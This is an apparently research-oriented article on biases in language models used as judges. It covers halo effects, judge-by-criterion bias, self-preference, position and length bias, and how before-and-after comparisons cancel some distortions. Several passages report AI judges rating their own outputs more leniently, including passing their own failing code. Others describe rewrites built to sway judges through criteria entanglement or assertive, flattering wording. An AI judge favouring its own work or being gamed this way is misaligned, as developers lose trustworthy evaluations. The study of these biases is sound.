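A judge with extreme halo scores every criterion from a single overall impression of the response. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark built from 500 difficult user queries. Four judges compared each model's answer with a baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict, all in the same reply. The rank correlation between criteria was above .93 for most pairs, even though the prompt included an instruction not to mix criteria.

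This figure includes true correlation because it comes from the scores, not from residuals. The models under test ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125m, a 2022 model with 125 million parameters. Such a small model will usually answer worse on almost every criterion, so even a judge without halo would produce high correlations. The figure shows that the five scores carried little separate information in this benchmark, but it does not show how much of the overlap came from the judges.

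Feuer and colleagues also tested how well the five criterion scores predicted each judge's overall verdict. They used a linear regression and then a more flexible one that added squares and products of the scores. The best fit left this much of the variation in verdicts unexplained:

| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
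| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

They conclude that many judges do not follow their own rubrics. This is probably true of the worst cases, but some of the unexplained variation has other causes. The prompt asked judges to decide how much each criterion should count for the task at hand. A judge that followed this instruction might give most weight to correctness on one query and to style on another, and the difference would appear as unexplained variation in a single regression over all queries. In addition, 13 to 17 per cent of DeepSeek's scores in the runs without reasoning were missing or unreadable, and the scoring program recorded these as ties.

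Converting the verdicts into a ranking hides the problem. Arena-Hard Auto turns wins and losses into one rating per model, similar to a chess player's Elo rating, and after this step the criteria explain at least 99.8 per cent of the variation. Readers who see only a rating or an overall win rate therefore cannot tell whether the principles determined the verdicts, so developers should also report scores for each principle.

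Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, tried to provoke halo. They use the term "criteria entanglement" for a judge's tendency to give similar scores on all its criteria. They had a DeepSeek model rewrite pieces of creative writing to exploit this tendency while keeping the meaning, and counted how often a judge's score rose by at least half a point. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, this happened for 34 per cent of the rewritten pieces, against 8 per cent in a baseline without rewriting. Across five judges, the rate ranged from 4 to 19 per cent in the baseline and from 19 to 38 per cent after rewriting.

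The effect was weaker in role-play, where GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 15 to 9 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute this to the role-play rubric, which treats each dimension independently. But they measured rises in score, and some scores may have risen because the rewrite improved the piece. The experiment shows that judges are easy to sway when they apply several criteria, but it doesn't measure how much a judge's impression on one criterion affects its scores on the others.

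### One call per criterion

One remedy is to ask about one criterion at a time, so that the judge's context contains no other scores. Sunkavalli tested this with six of the cheaper judges on 125 essays, using 3,750 calls. Median residual halo fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges improved. Some halo may well remain, because the judge still reads the whole essay each time and can form the same impression.

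Judging each criterion in a separate call does not reliably make judges more accurate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared separate calls with a single call covering the whole rubric. They tested three inexpensive judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on nine human-labelled datasets, with 5,003 judgements per judge in each mode. Of the 27 comparisons between modes, 16 showed accuracies within five percentage points of each other, seven were inconclusive and four showed a significant difference. The single call was more accurate in two of those four, by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini, both on essays by learners of English. It was less accurate in the other two, by 5.3 points for Luna on long answers to questions and 4.5 for Gemini on assistant replies.

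These results are compatible with Sunkavalli's, because accuracy and halo are different properties. A judge that is wrong on a fifth of the answers for each criterion has the same accuracy whether its mistakes fall on the same answers or on different ones, but the mistakes show halo only if they fall on the same answers. Rao and Callison-Burch did not calculate a halo statistic, but on the learner essays, Luna's accuracy rose from 13 to 31 per cent on syntax and from 8 to 19 per cent on phraseology when it read the whole rubric, and fell from 45 to 33 per cent on cohesion. If the human raters let a general impression affect every trait, a judge that does the same may match them better overall, and its higher accuracy would then partly reflect shared halo.

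Switching between whole-rubric and separate calls also changed 24 per cent of Luna's verdicts, 12 per cent of Gemini's and 23 per cent of DeepSeek's. Repeating identical whole-rubric requests on a sample changed 14, 7 and 12 per cent, so random variation accounts for perhaps half of these changes. The changes between modes are another reason to grade both versions of an assistant in the same mode. Separate calls needed 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, because judges write about each criterion in either mode and that text accounts for most of the cost.

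Li and colleagues found another trade-off in role-play dialogues with up to 20 known flaws. Judges that checked all dimensions together never reported more than about 15 flaws. Checking one dimension at a time removed this limit, but the judges then reported one or two flaws in dialogues that had none. Such false alarms could hide a small improvement on a principle that an assistant nearly always satisfies.

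*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that language models can distinguish between criteria. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 scored the 1,600 news summaries in SummEval, a public benchmark, with a separate call for each of its four criteria. Expert raters had distinguished between these criteria, while crowd workers had rated them almost interchangeably.

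Haldar and colleagues examined the judges' internal activations during scoring. For each criterion, they found a different set of 42 to 87 features that distinguished good summaries from bad ones. A simple statistical model built on these features usually agreed with the experts better than the judge's own score did. The difference was largest on fluency, where both judges' scores agreed with the experts less than chance would produce, possibly because the rubric penalised formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case. A judge may therefore distinguish between criteria internally even when its scores don't show it.

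### How polish raises every score

Halo can turn an improvement in style into an apparent improvement on every principle. Suppose training teaches the Crewe assistant to write smoother sentences with tidier formatting, and nothing else. The judge's general impression improves and adds 0.4 logits to its scores on all five principles. Each pass rate of 50 per cent becomes 60 per cent, including the one for "admit uncertainty", although the new answers admit no more uncertainty than the old ones. The rating model's estimate of response quality rises by 0.4 logits, because the quality term represents a rise on every criterion, so the residuals don't show the halo effect.

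Style predicts a good deal of how people and models judge responses. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested predictors that used only the surface form of two responses, not their meaning. These predictors reproduced 55 to 67 per cent of the labels in five public collections, including 67.4 per cent of human votes in the widely used MT-Bench benchmark. Guessing between two responses would get about half right. Style and substance often go together, so this doesn't prove that style caused the votes, but it shows that a developer can't assume style's influence is negligible.

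The same paper sets two conditions for a valid judge. The judge's verdict should stay the same after an edit that leaves the property of interest alone, and it should change after a small edit that alters that property. Each condition suggests a test for halo that doesn't depend on the rating model. A developer can polish the old answers without changing their content and score them again. Any rise in the score for admitting uncertainty estimates how much polish contributes to it. The developer can then alter one sentence so that the assistant falsely claims to know today's platforms. The score for admitting uncertainty should fall, while the score for concision should not change.

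Untrained principles provide another check. If "be direct" gains 0.9 logits and four untrained principles gain 0.4 each, only 0.5 of the gain is specific to directness. The other 0.4 could be halo or real improvement, because an assistant that learns to be direct may also become more concise. Subtracting the 0.4 gives a cautious estimate of what the model learned about directness, and the polishing test can help show whether it is too cautious.

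### How much evidence five criteria provide

Even when halo doesn't favour either version, it makes a gain look more certain than it is. A developer who averages scores on five principles may calculate the margin of error as if each principle were a separate measurement. If the errors are correlated, they cancel less. The effective number of criteria is the number of independent ones that would give an equally precise average:

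effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of criteria and r is the correlation between each pair of their errors. The formula follows from the variance of an average. If the errors are independent and have equal variance, the variance of their average is the variance of one error divided by k. If they are correlated, that result is multiplied by 1 + (k − 1) × r.

With five criteria and the audit's average of .264, the factor is 2.056 and the effective number is 5 / 2.056, or about 2.4. The true standard error is 1.43 times the one calculated assuming independence. A gain of 0.25 logits with a reported standard error of 0.10 would look statistically significant, but the correct standard error is 0.14, so chance could plausibly produce a gain that large.

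The calculation assumes that errors are equally large on all criteria, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the developer averages the criteria with equal weight. It also uses the residual correlation as the correlation between errors, which is probably an underestimate if the quality estimate has absorbed some of the halo. The .264 comes from essay competencies, so the figure for an assistant's principles could be quite different. Across the audit's judges, the effective number ranges from 3.1 at a halo of .15 to 1.7 at .49. For the six judges that Sunkavalli tested with separate calls, the drop in median halo from .31 to .16 would raise the effective number from 2.2 to 3.0.

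Counting the principles that improved has the same weakness. If nothing has really changed and the errors are independent, all five scores will rise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. If the errors are normally distributed and each pair has a correlation of .264, all five scores will rise about 9 per cent of the time.

Longer lists of principles don't solve this. At the same correlation of .264, ten criteria give as much information as 3.0 independent ones, fifty give as much as 3.6, and no list can exceed 1 / .264, or 3.8. Money is better spent on new responses than on extra criteria or extra judges.

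## Judges that are biased on particular criteria or towards particular authors

Halo makes a judge's scores on different criteria too similar. A judge can also be lenient on one criterion and strict on another, or more generous to one author than to the rest. A severity term can't represent either pattern, because it is a single number for everything the judge scores. Analysts therefore add an interaction term, which belongs to a particular combination of judge and criterion:

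ln(P / (1 − P)) = quality − difficulty − severity − bias(judge, criterion)

A positive bias means that the judge is stricter on that criterion than its severity and the criterion's difficulty would predict.

### Two judges and two criteria

Suppose judges A and B grade responses of quality 0 on "be direct" and "admit uncertainty". Each row of the table has only one effect, of 0.5 logits in either direction.

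| Only effect present | A, direct | A, uncertainty | B, direct | B, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 62% | 62% | 38% | 38% |
| Difficulty | 62% | 38% | 62% | 38% |
| Judge-by-criterion bias | 62% | 38% | 38% | 62% |

In the last row, each judge and each principle has a pass rate of 50 per cent, so an analyst who estimated only severity and difficulty would find no differences between the judges or between the principles. But judge A is 1.0 logit more lenient than judge B on directness and 1.0 logit more severe on uncertainty. Making A stricter by 1.0 logit on everything would close the first gap and widen the second to 2.0. Any overall correction shifts A by the same amount on both principles, so it can't remove both gaps.

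The four pass rates don't show whether judge A is too lenient on directness or judge B is too strict. More judges would show which of the two is unusual, but only an outside standard, such as human scores, can show which is right.

Winsteps describes two ways to add these terms in Facets. The program can estimate quality, difficulty and severity as usual and then report the interactions separately, or it can estimate everything together, so that the interactions change the other estimates. The first is enough to audit the judges, but a developer who wants corrected scores needs the second.

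### Nine models on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol estimated such terms for their nine models on the hate speech questionnaire, with comment scores and item difficulties fixed at the values from human ratings. They used 70 comments, each with more than 200 human ratings.

All nine models flagged comments as hateful more readily than the median person did. On the human scale, their severities ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. A difference of 1.27 logits multiplies the odds of choosing a more hateful answer over the next milder one by about 3.6. In a larger group of 33 models, more capable models tended to flag comments less readily (r = 0.52).

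This general readiness to flag varies widely between items. Of the 90 combinations of model and item, 30 had a significant interaction term, when chance alone would produce fewer than ten. All nine models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their severity predicted, and they generally flagged dehumanisation, violence and genocide less readily than it predicted. About 88 per cent of both people and models agreed that one comment about disabled people was violent, but 75 per cent of people also thought it called for genocide, while only one of the nine models did. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the most serious items literally but call almost any negative remark near a named group hate speech, possibly because of safety training. Correcting for each model's overall severity would not remove these biases on particular items.

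Without the human values, the bias that all nine models share on "hate speech" would simply have looked like an easier item.

Measuring agreement would not have revealed the problem either. The models agreed with one another more than people did on nine of the ten items. On the hate speech item, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.861 among the models and 0.662 among people, yet the models agreed less with the median person on this item than on any other (average weighted kappa 0.700). On the violence item, the models' average kappa with the median person was 0.872, even though the item's answer categories were disordered.

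Reversing the questionnaire, so that it began with genocide and ended with sentiment, made most models less likely to flag comments. The change was significant for the four least capable models, and for GPT-OSS 120B it cut the odds of choosing the next more hateful answer by 46 per cent. A judge that scores a whole list of principles in one call could be similarly sensitive to their order. In a separate test, all nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicted.

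### Severe judges and prohibitions

Sachdeva and Boudol call a rater severe if the rater flags less, which is the opposite of what most readers would expect. They use the usual equation, in which a severe rater gives lower scores, but a higher score on their questionnaire means a more hateful comment. All nine models are lenient by this convention, meaning that they flag more. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, a high score means a good summary, so a severe rater is a strict one.

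The same confusion can arise when a developer words a principle as a prohibition. For "do not lecture the user", the judge might answer either "does the response comply?" or "does the response lecture?" A judge that is too quick to see lecturing will rarely answer yes to the first question and often answer yes to the second, so it will look severe on one and lenient on the other.

If half the criteria ask about compliance and half about violations, a judge that is 0.5 logits too strict on all of them will have an estimated severity of about zero. Its strictness will instead appear as interaction terms of 0.5 logits in both directions, caused entirely by the wording. The analyst can prevent this by recoding every score before the analysis so that higher always means better adherence. Recoding doesn't help if the judge misreads the negation. HealthBench includes undesirable properties such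 as "Is overly verbose" among its checks, and its prompt has to explain to the judge that a concise response does not meet this criterion.

### Favouring an author

A judge shows self-preference when it is extra lenient towards its own outputs or those of its model family. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) describes it as a model rating its own text above other text that human annotators consider equally good. In the rating model, self-preference is an interaction between judge and author.

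*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing a judge's scores for its own model family with its scores for other families is a poor measure of self-preference, because the difference mostly reflects which family writes better. Models from four open families compared one another's answers to 194 prompts in both orders, giving 9,312 judgements. Judges graded text from other models in their own family, but never their own text. The table shows the share of comparisons each family won, with ties counted as half a win.

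| Author's family | Judge from the same family | Other three judges | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

Comparing how different judges treat the same author shows that the Qwen and Yi judges are equally biased towards their own families (last column). The obvious measure puts Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's slightly below zero. It misses Yi's bias because the Yi judge gave its own family about half of the wins, even though the other judges gave Yi much less.

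*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) made the same kind of comparison with eight recent models. Each model ranked all eight models' answers to each of 620 questions from practising doctors. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight models did this, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol). The average is slightly inflated, because each of the other judges also moves its own answer up and so pushes the rest down. If all eight judges did this equally, the true shift would be about 1.07 places.

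Raw scores can hide self-preference. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. It is probably a severe judge that is less severe with itself. Win rates can exaggerate self-preference. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4 per cent of its competitors, but the panel also ranked Opus first by a wide margin.

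### Yes-or-no checks

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests whether judges show favouritism even on checks that seem to leave little room for it, such as "does the response contain no commas?" It uses twelve models from five families, each as both judge and author, and two benchmarks on which a program can determine the right verdict. IFEval has 541 prompts with checkable instructions, and the selection from LiveCodeBench has 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests.

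For each judge, they took only the checks that an answer had failed and measured how often the judge passed it anyway. They then divided this false-pass rate for the judge's own answers by its average rate for answers by models from other families. A judge that is equally lenient with its own answers and those of other families has a ratio of 1, however lenient it is.

| Judge and benchmark | False passes, own answers | False passes, other families | Ratio |
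|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, LiveCodeBench | 79% | 68% | 1.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, LiveCodeBench | 30% | 17% | 1.78 |
| GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 38% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-5, IFEval | 22% | 15% | 1.47 |

Llama 4 Scout passed most of the failing code, whichever model wrote it. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code, with 97 per cent of its verdicts correct, but it had by far the highest ratio of the pass rate for its own failing code to the pass rate for other models' failing code. The ratio exaggerates the contrast between the two judges, because Scout passed 68 per cent of other models' failing code and so could not have a ratio above 1.47. The gap is still large in logits, where the difference between the two pass rates is 0.6 for Scout and 3.5 for GPT-5.

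On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. On IFEval, eleven were above 1, but only two of these results were statistically significant. GPT-5's IFEval ratio is based on only 32 failed checks.

Strong models may also make subtler mistakes, which any judge would be more likely to miss. To test this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5's verdicts on its own code with its verdicts on code from other strong models, one at a time, using only tests that GPT-5 and the other model had both failed. The ratio fell to between 5 and 12, depending on the other model. Subtle mistakes therefore explain part of the original ratio, but probably not all of it.

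HealthBench has no program to supply the right verdicts, so the study used a majority vote of five judges as the reference. It subtracted the reference score from each judge's score for a model, then removed the judge's general severity by subtracting its average difference across all models. The remainder is how much the judge overrated or underrated that particular model, in points out of 100. Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points and GPT-5 by 4.6. Gemma 3 4B is a weak model, and a judge that compresses the scale will also overrate weak models. But it overrated the two Llama models, which scored even lower, by only 0.5 and 1.6 points, so compression can't be the main explanation. Self-preference was not universal, since both Llama judges passed fewer of their own failures than of other families' failures.

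On IFEval, pairwise comparison produced considerably more self-preference than yes-or-no checks or a single overall score, which were about equal. Judges that saw one check at a time showed slightly more self-preference than judges that saw all the checks together. Separate calls reduced halo in Sunkavalli's test, but this result suggests they may slightly increase self-preference. The comparison left out GPT-5 and the Claude models because of cost.

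Using a panel of judges helps only partly. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the LiveCodeBench ratio for GPT-5's answers from 20.15 to 4.18. Much of the remaining excess probably comes from mistakes that the other judges also missed, because GPT-5 had one of the five votes and could change the result only when the other four were split evenly. On tests that all twelve models' code had failed, the five judges agreed more than they would by chance (Krippendorff's alpha 0.154), so they tended to pass the same failing code.

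### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of authorship from that of writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and the same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7. Because no model wrote any text, a judge could not recognise its own style.

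Without labels, seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly. When Chae and colleagues controlled for judge severity and selection quality, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. The judges differed widely, though, so this average may combine some that favour their own selections with others that mark them down.

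In the second experiment, the judge was told, truthfully or not, that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Scores were 0.43 points higher with the first label than with the second. The real author made no significant difference. Compared with their scores for unlabelled selections, six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's. In a repeat with research proposals, scored from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. A label can therefore also produce a judge-by-criterion bias.

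By contrast, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, when Ansari and colleagues showed the judges the names of the models. The two results are compatible because a judge that sees the words "your own" doesn't have to infer from a name that it wrote the response. If a self-revision system presents a draft to the judge as "your previous answer", that label alone may raise the draft's score. Developers can avoid this by removing any mention of the author from the judge's prompt.

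Removing labels doesn't remove the style of the text. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned roughly twice the average probability per token (a word or part of a word) to text from their own family as to other text. Adjusting for this reduced the same-family effect by 61 per cent, but this adjustment can't establish that familiarity causes the preference. Pombal and colleagues found evidence for recognition instead. Among nine open models judging code, the ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own answers that it recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't.

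### What if the judge's own answer is better?

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are correct. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using pairs of answers to mathematics, factual and coding questions in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct 97 per cent of the time. Most of its self-preference was justified because its answers were seldom wrong. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred that answer in 86 per cent of cases.

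Even the 86 per cent is not all favouritism, because a model that can't solve a problem may be unable to recognise a wrong solution by anyone. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a judge's support for its own wrong answer with its support for another model's wrong answer to the same question, and counts only the extra support for its own answer as self-preference. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35 per cent of being the better one, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, this correction removed about 90 per cent of the measured self-preference, and about half of the individual results were still statistically significant.

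This is a strong reason to distrust the older, larger figures. It is a weaker reason to distrust the ratio from Pombal and colleagues, which already compares the judge's own failures with other models' failures. The matching is also imperfect in both studies, because two wrong answers can differ in how convincing they are. A judge may also prefer its own wrong answer because it reaches the same wrong conclusion again when grading, even if it has no bias towards its own responses.

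To answer the objection fully, a researcher needs an independent verdict on whether each response meets the criterion, and responses by other authors that received the same verdict. Programs can supply these verdicts for code and arithmetic. For "be direct", people would have to score the responses on that principle without knowing who wrote them. Awuni and colleagues collected similar verdicts on general quality from two annotators, who agreed on 266 of 400 comparisons. Adding these verdicts to the analysis barely changed the same-family effect (from 0.37 to 0.38 logits). Better answers therefore don't seem to explain the effect, although the annotators' limited agreement means they may have missed small differences in quality.

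A panel of language models is an inferior substitute for human raters. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that language model judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tend to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same behaviour do not.

### Vague principles that a model chose

None of these studies measured self-preference on principles that the graded model had chosen. We infer that grades on vague principles of this kind, such as "be assertive", are especially prone to this bias.

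A judge may favour its own responses more when it can't verify whether they meet a criterion, because it has more room to rely on familiarity or a general impression. On IFEval, self-preference fell when Pombal and colleagues removed the checks on which judges disagreed most. On HealthBench, it was stronger for checks in the themes of communication and emergency referrals. Being the response's author multiplied a judge's odds of a false pass by 6.5 times as much on communication checks as on checks without a theme, but this estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 38.

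Other results from the same study are evidence against vagueness itself being the cause. Self-preference was no stronger on HealthBench's criteria for communication quality than on those for accuracy, and the highest ratios came from code tests, which are completely precise. But the judge had to predict the outcome of those tests by reading the code. Self-preference may instead depend on how easily the judge can check the answer, in which case "be assertive" and a difficult code test would both be prone to it because both are hard to check.

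Self-chosen principles may add another risk. If the assistant interprets "be assertive" as "leave out qualifications", a judge from the same family may do the same, while people may expect something else. A principle that a model picks also resembles a self-description, and judges' ratings seem to follow such descriptions more than people's ratings do. Both ideas are plausible extrapolations from the evidence, but nobody appears to have tested either.

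A direct test would compare a vague principle with a checkable version of it. For the Crewe assistant, judges from several families could score the same responses first on "be direct" and then on "does the first sentence say whether she will make the train?", and people could score a sample on both. If the judge-by-author term were larger for "be direct", vagueness would be part of the cause.

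## What a before-and-after comparison cancels and what it leaves

If the same judge grades an old and a new version of an assistant on the same criterion, a developer can estimate the gain without knowing how severe the judge is or how difficult the criterion is. The rating model has one equation for each version:

old version: ln(P / (1 − P)) = old quality − difficulty − severity

new version: ln(P / (1 − P)) = new quality − difficulty − severity

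Subtracting the old version's equation from the new version's gives:

gain = new quality − old quality

Difficulty and severity have the same values in both equations, so they cancel. The thresholds of a five-point scale cancel too, and so does a judge's extra severity on one criterion, if it is the same for both versions. If the judge or the criterion changes between versions, the difference in severity or difficulty stays in the result, and a developer could report a gain of 2.5 logits for an assistant that had improved by 0.5.

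### The same gain in percentages

Judge severity and criterion difficulty cancel only when the before-and-after difference is measured in logits. The table shows a true gain of 0.5 logits from three starting points. A low starting point may reflect a severe judge, a difficult criterion or a weak assistant.

| Old pass rate | New pass rate | Gain, points | Only the new response passes | Only the old response passes | New response's share of these |
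|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 3 | 7.6% | 4.6% | 62% |
| 50% | 62% | 12 | 31.1% | 18.9% | 62% |
| 95% | 97% | 2 | 4.8% | 2.9% | 62% |

A gain of about 0.5 logits raises a pass rate of 50 per cent by 12 points but a pass rate of 95 per cent by only 2. A rise of 2 points corresponds to about 0.08 logits from 50 per cent and 0.53 from 95 per cent.

Converting an average pass rate to logits solves only part of the problem, because prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose the old version passes on 12 per cent of hard prompts and 88 per cent of easy ones, with equal numbers of each. A gain of 0.5 logits on every prompt raises these rates to 18 and 92 per cent, and the average from 50 to 55 per cent. Converted to logits, the rise in the average is only 0.21, less than half the true gain. Developers should therefore fit the model to individual verdicts, with a term for each prompt, instead of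 converting the average.

### Letting the judge do the subtraction

For a pairwise comparison, where P is the probability that the judge picks the new response, the model becomes:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = new quality − old quality

A gain of 0.5 logits gives a win rate of 62 per cent, whatever the severity or difficulty. The last three columns of the table show how this follows from single verdicts, if a judge's verdicts on the two responses are independent. When the judge passes only one response, that response has in effect won, and in every row the new response wins 62 per cent of these cases. Andrich derived this equivalence for questionnaires in 1978, in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*. A direct comparison removes severity "experimentally", whereas with single verdicts the analyst has to remove it statistically.

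British examination boards used pairwise comparison partly to remove the effect of differences in examiners' personal standards. Their examiners had previously decided whether scripts from other boards were above or below the standard for a grade, which works only if all the examiners have the same standard in mind. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, shows that these personal standards cancel when examiners only have to say which of two scripts is better. A Rasch model is therefore unnecessary if its only purpose is to remove severity from such data.

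### When 50 per cent means no gain

A win rate of 50 per cent means no gain only if two equally good responses would each win half the time. This requires showing each version first equally often, counting ties as half a win, and not choosing the criterion because it suits one version. A model that always picks its best criterion out of five could win 64 per cent of comparisons without being better overall. If a third of comparisons are ties and the developer counts them as losses, two equally good versions will each score 33 per cent.

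The baseline also changes when each version is compared with a third model instead of with the other version. Suppose the old version wins 30 per cent of its comparisons with a strong reference model and the new version wins 41 per cent. Bramley points out that differences in logits add up across a shared opponent. The new version is therefore about 0.5 logits better than the old one, even though it still loses most of its comparisons with the reference model.

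### Does pairwise grading make rater models unnecessary?

Pairwise grading cancels only what affects both responses equally, including severity and difficulty, so a developer doesn't need to model the judge's severity. Andrich notes that a generous mood cancels because it raises both items, but a particular taste for one of them does not cancel. Bramley recommends using a model to check the judges, because its residuals can reveal an examiner who has an unusual idea of quality or favours scripts from their own exam board.

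Language models used as judges have several biases, including one related to the order of the responses. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the first response's share of wins differed from 50 per cent by 0.2 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge and by 19.2 points with the small Qwen 3 8B. Among the older open models that Awuni and colleagues tested, swapping the order of the responses changed the winner in 55.4 per cent of verdicts. Independent random errors could reverse at most half of the verdicts, so the order must have influenced these judges.

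In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges compared pairs of summaries of 200 newspaper articles, seeing each pair in both orders. The winner changed in between 24 and 53 per cent of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article from the top of the prompt to the bottom could reverse a judge's preference.

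Allowing the judge to answer "equal" and having it consider each criterion before giving its verdict reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65 per cent. This makes judges more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. Bramley reports from the examination boards' earlier method that real differences disappear if judges use such a middle category freely enough.

The usual remedy for position preference is to run each comparison in both orders and average the results. This restores the 50 per cent baseline for equally good responses, but it makes real gains look smaller. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated position terms for three judges of summaries, from −0.11 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where a negative value favours the second position. If these terms are in logits, a new response with a true lead of 0.5 logits would win 14 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's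 comparisons when it comes first and 95 per cent when it comes second. The average is 54 per cent, compared with 62 per cent if the judge had no position preference. A developer who converted the 54 per cent back to logits would see a gain of 0.16 instead of 0.5.

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a general rule for this shrinkage. For responses of nearly equal quality, averaging over both orders multiplies the apparent gain by about 1 − D², where D is the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good responses minus the probability that it picks the second. If a judge picks the first 90 per cent of the time, D is 0.8 and 36 per cent of the gain remains. The rule closely predicted the shrinkage for 15 real judges, with a correlation of 0.99 on a log scale.

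Their remedy is a rater model for pairwise data:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = sensitivity × (quality A − quality B) + position + length + family

P is the probability that the judge prefers response A, the one shown first. Sensitivity is how strongly the judge responds to differences in quality, and the other three terms are its preferences for a position, for longer or shorter responses, and for its own model family. Each judge has its own values for these terms. On the benchmark MT-Bench, adding the position term moved GPT-4 above Claude v1 into first place, which agrees with human votes.

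Pairwise grading needs a different rater model, and that model also has gaps. Liu and colleagues show that with only two model families, a judge's preference for one family can be impossible to distinguish from a difference in quality. In a before-and-after comparison, the family term is zero because both versions belong to the same family. But if training has made the new version's style more like the judge's, the rater model's estimate of quality will include any resulting preference.

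The subtraction also leaves in the effects of length and style. In the newspaper study, the longer summary won 74 per cent of decided comparisons, although winners and losers differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. After Zarei and colleagues enforced a word limit, which cut the average difference to about one word, the longer summary won 57 per cent. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can cover more of the article.

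Pairwise comparison may even strengthen such preferences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite the response that a judge had ranked lower to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewrite changed the judge's preference in about 35 per cent of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9 per cent of cases when the judge scored each response separately.

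Part of this contrast may arise because single scores are less sensitive to any difference between responses, real or not. When two responses followed their formatting instructions equally well, the judges gave them identical single scores in 85 to 93 per cent of cases but declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent of pairwise comparisons. The identical scores were correct in that test, but a judge that gives them so often might also miss a small improvement.

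The halo effect also occurs in pairwise comparisons. According to *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges of text and images, a judge comparing two responses on several criteria in one pass is more likely to prefer the same response on all of them.

### Which distortions remain

| Distortion | Effect on a difference in single scores | Effect on a pairwise win rate | Design feature that exposes it |
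|---|---|---|---|
| Judge severity | Cancels in logits if the judge stays the same | Cancels | Anchors that every judge scores |
| Criterion difficulty | Cancels in logits if the criteria stay the same | Cancels | Grading both versions on every criterion |
| A reading of one criterion that suits one version | Remains | Remains | Human scores on that criterion |
| Self-preference | Remains if training changes how closely the style matches the judge's | Remains, often stronger | Judges from several families |
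| Halo | Moves all criteria together | Favours the same response on all criteria | Irrelevant principles; one criterion per call |
| Position preference | Can affect the choice of score, but not which response appears first | Shifts the rate in one order; pulls the average of both towards 50% | Both orders, or a random order of scores |
| Taste for length or style | Remains, often weaker | Remains, often stronger | Rewrites that change only length or style |
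| Favourable choice of criterion | Remains | Raises the no-gain baseline above 50% | Principles that neither version chose |
| New judge at a later date | Adds the change in severity | Severity cancels, but the judge's tastes may change | Rescoring the anchors |

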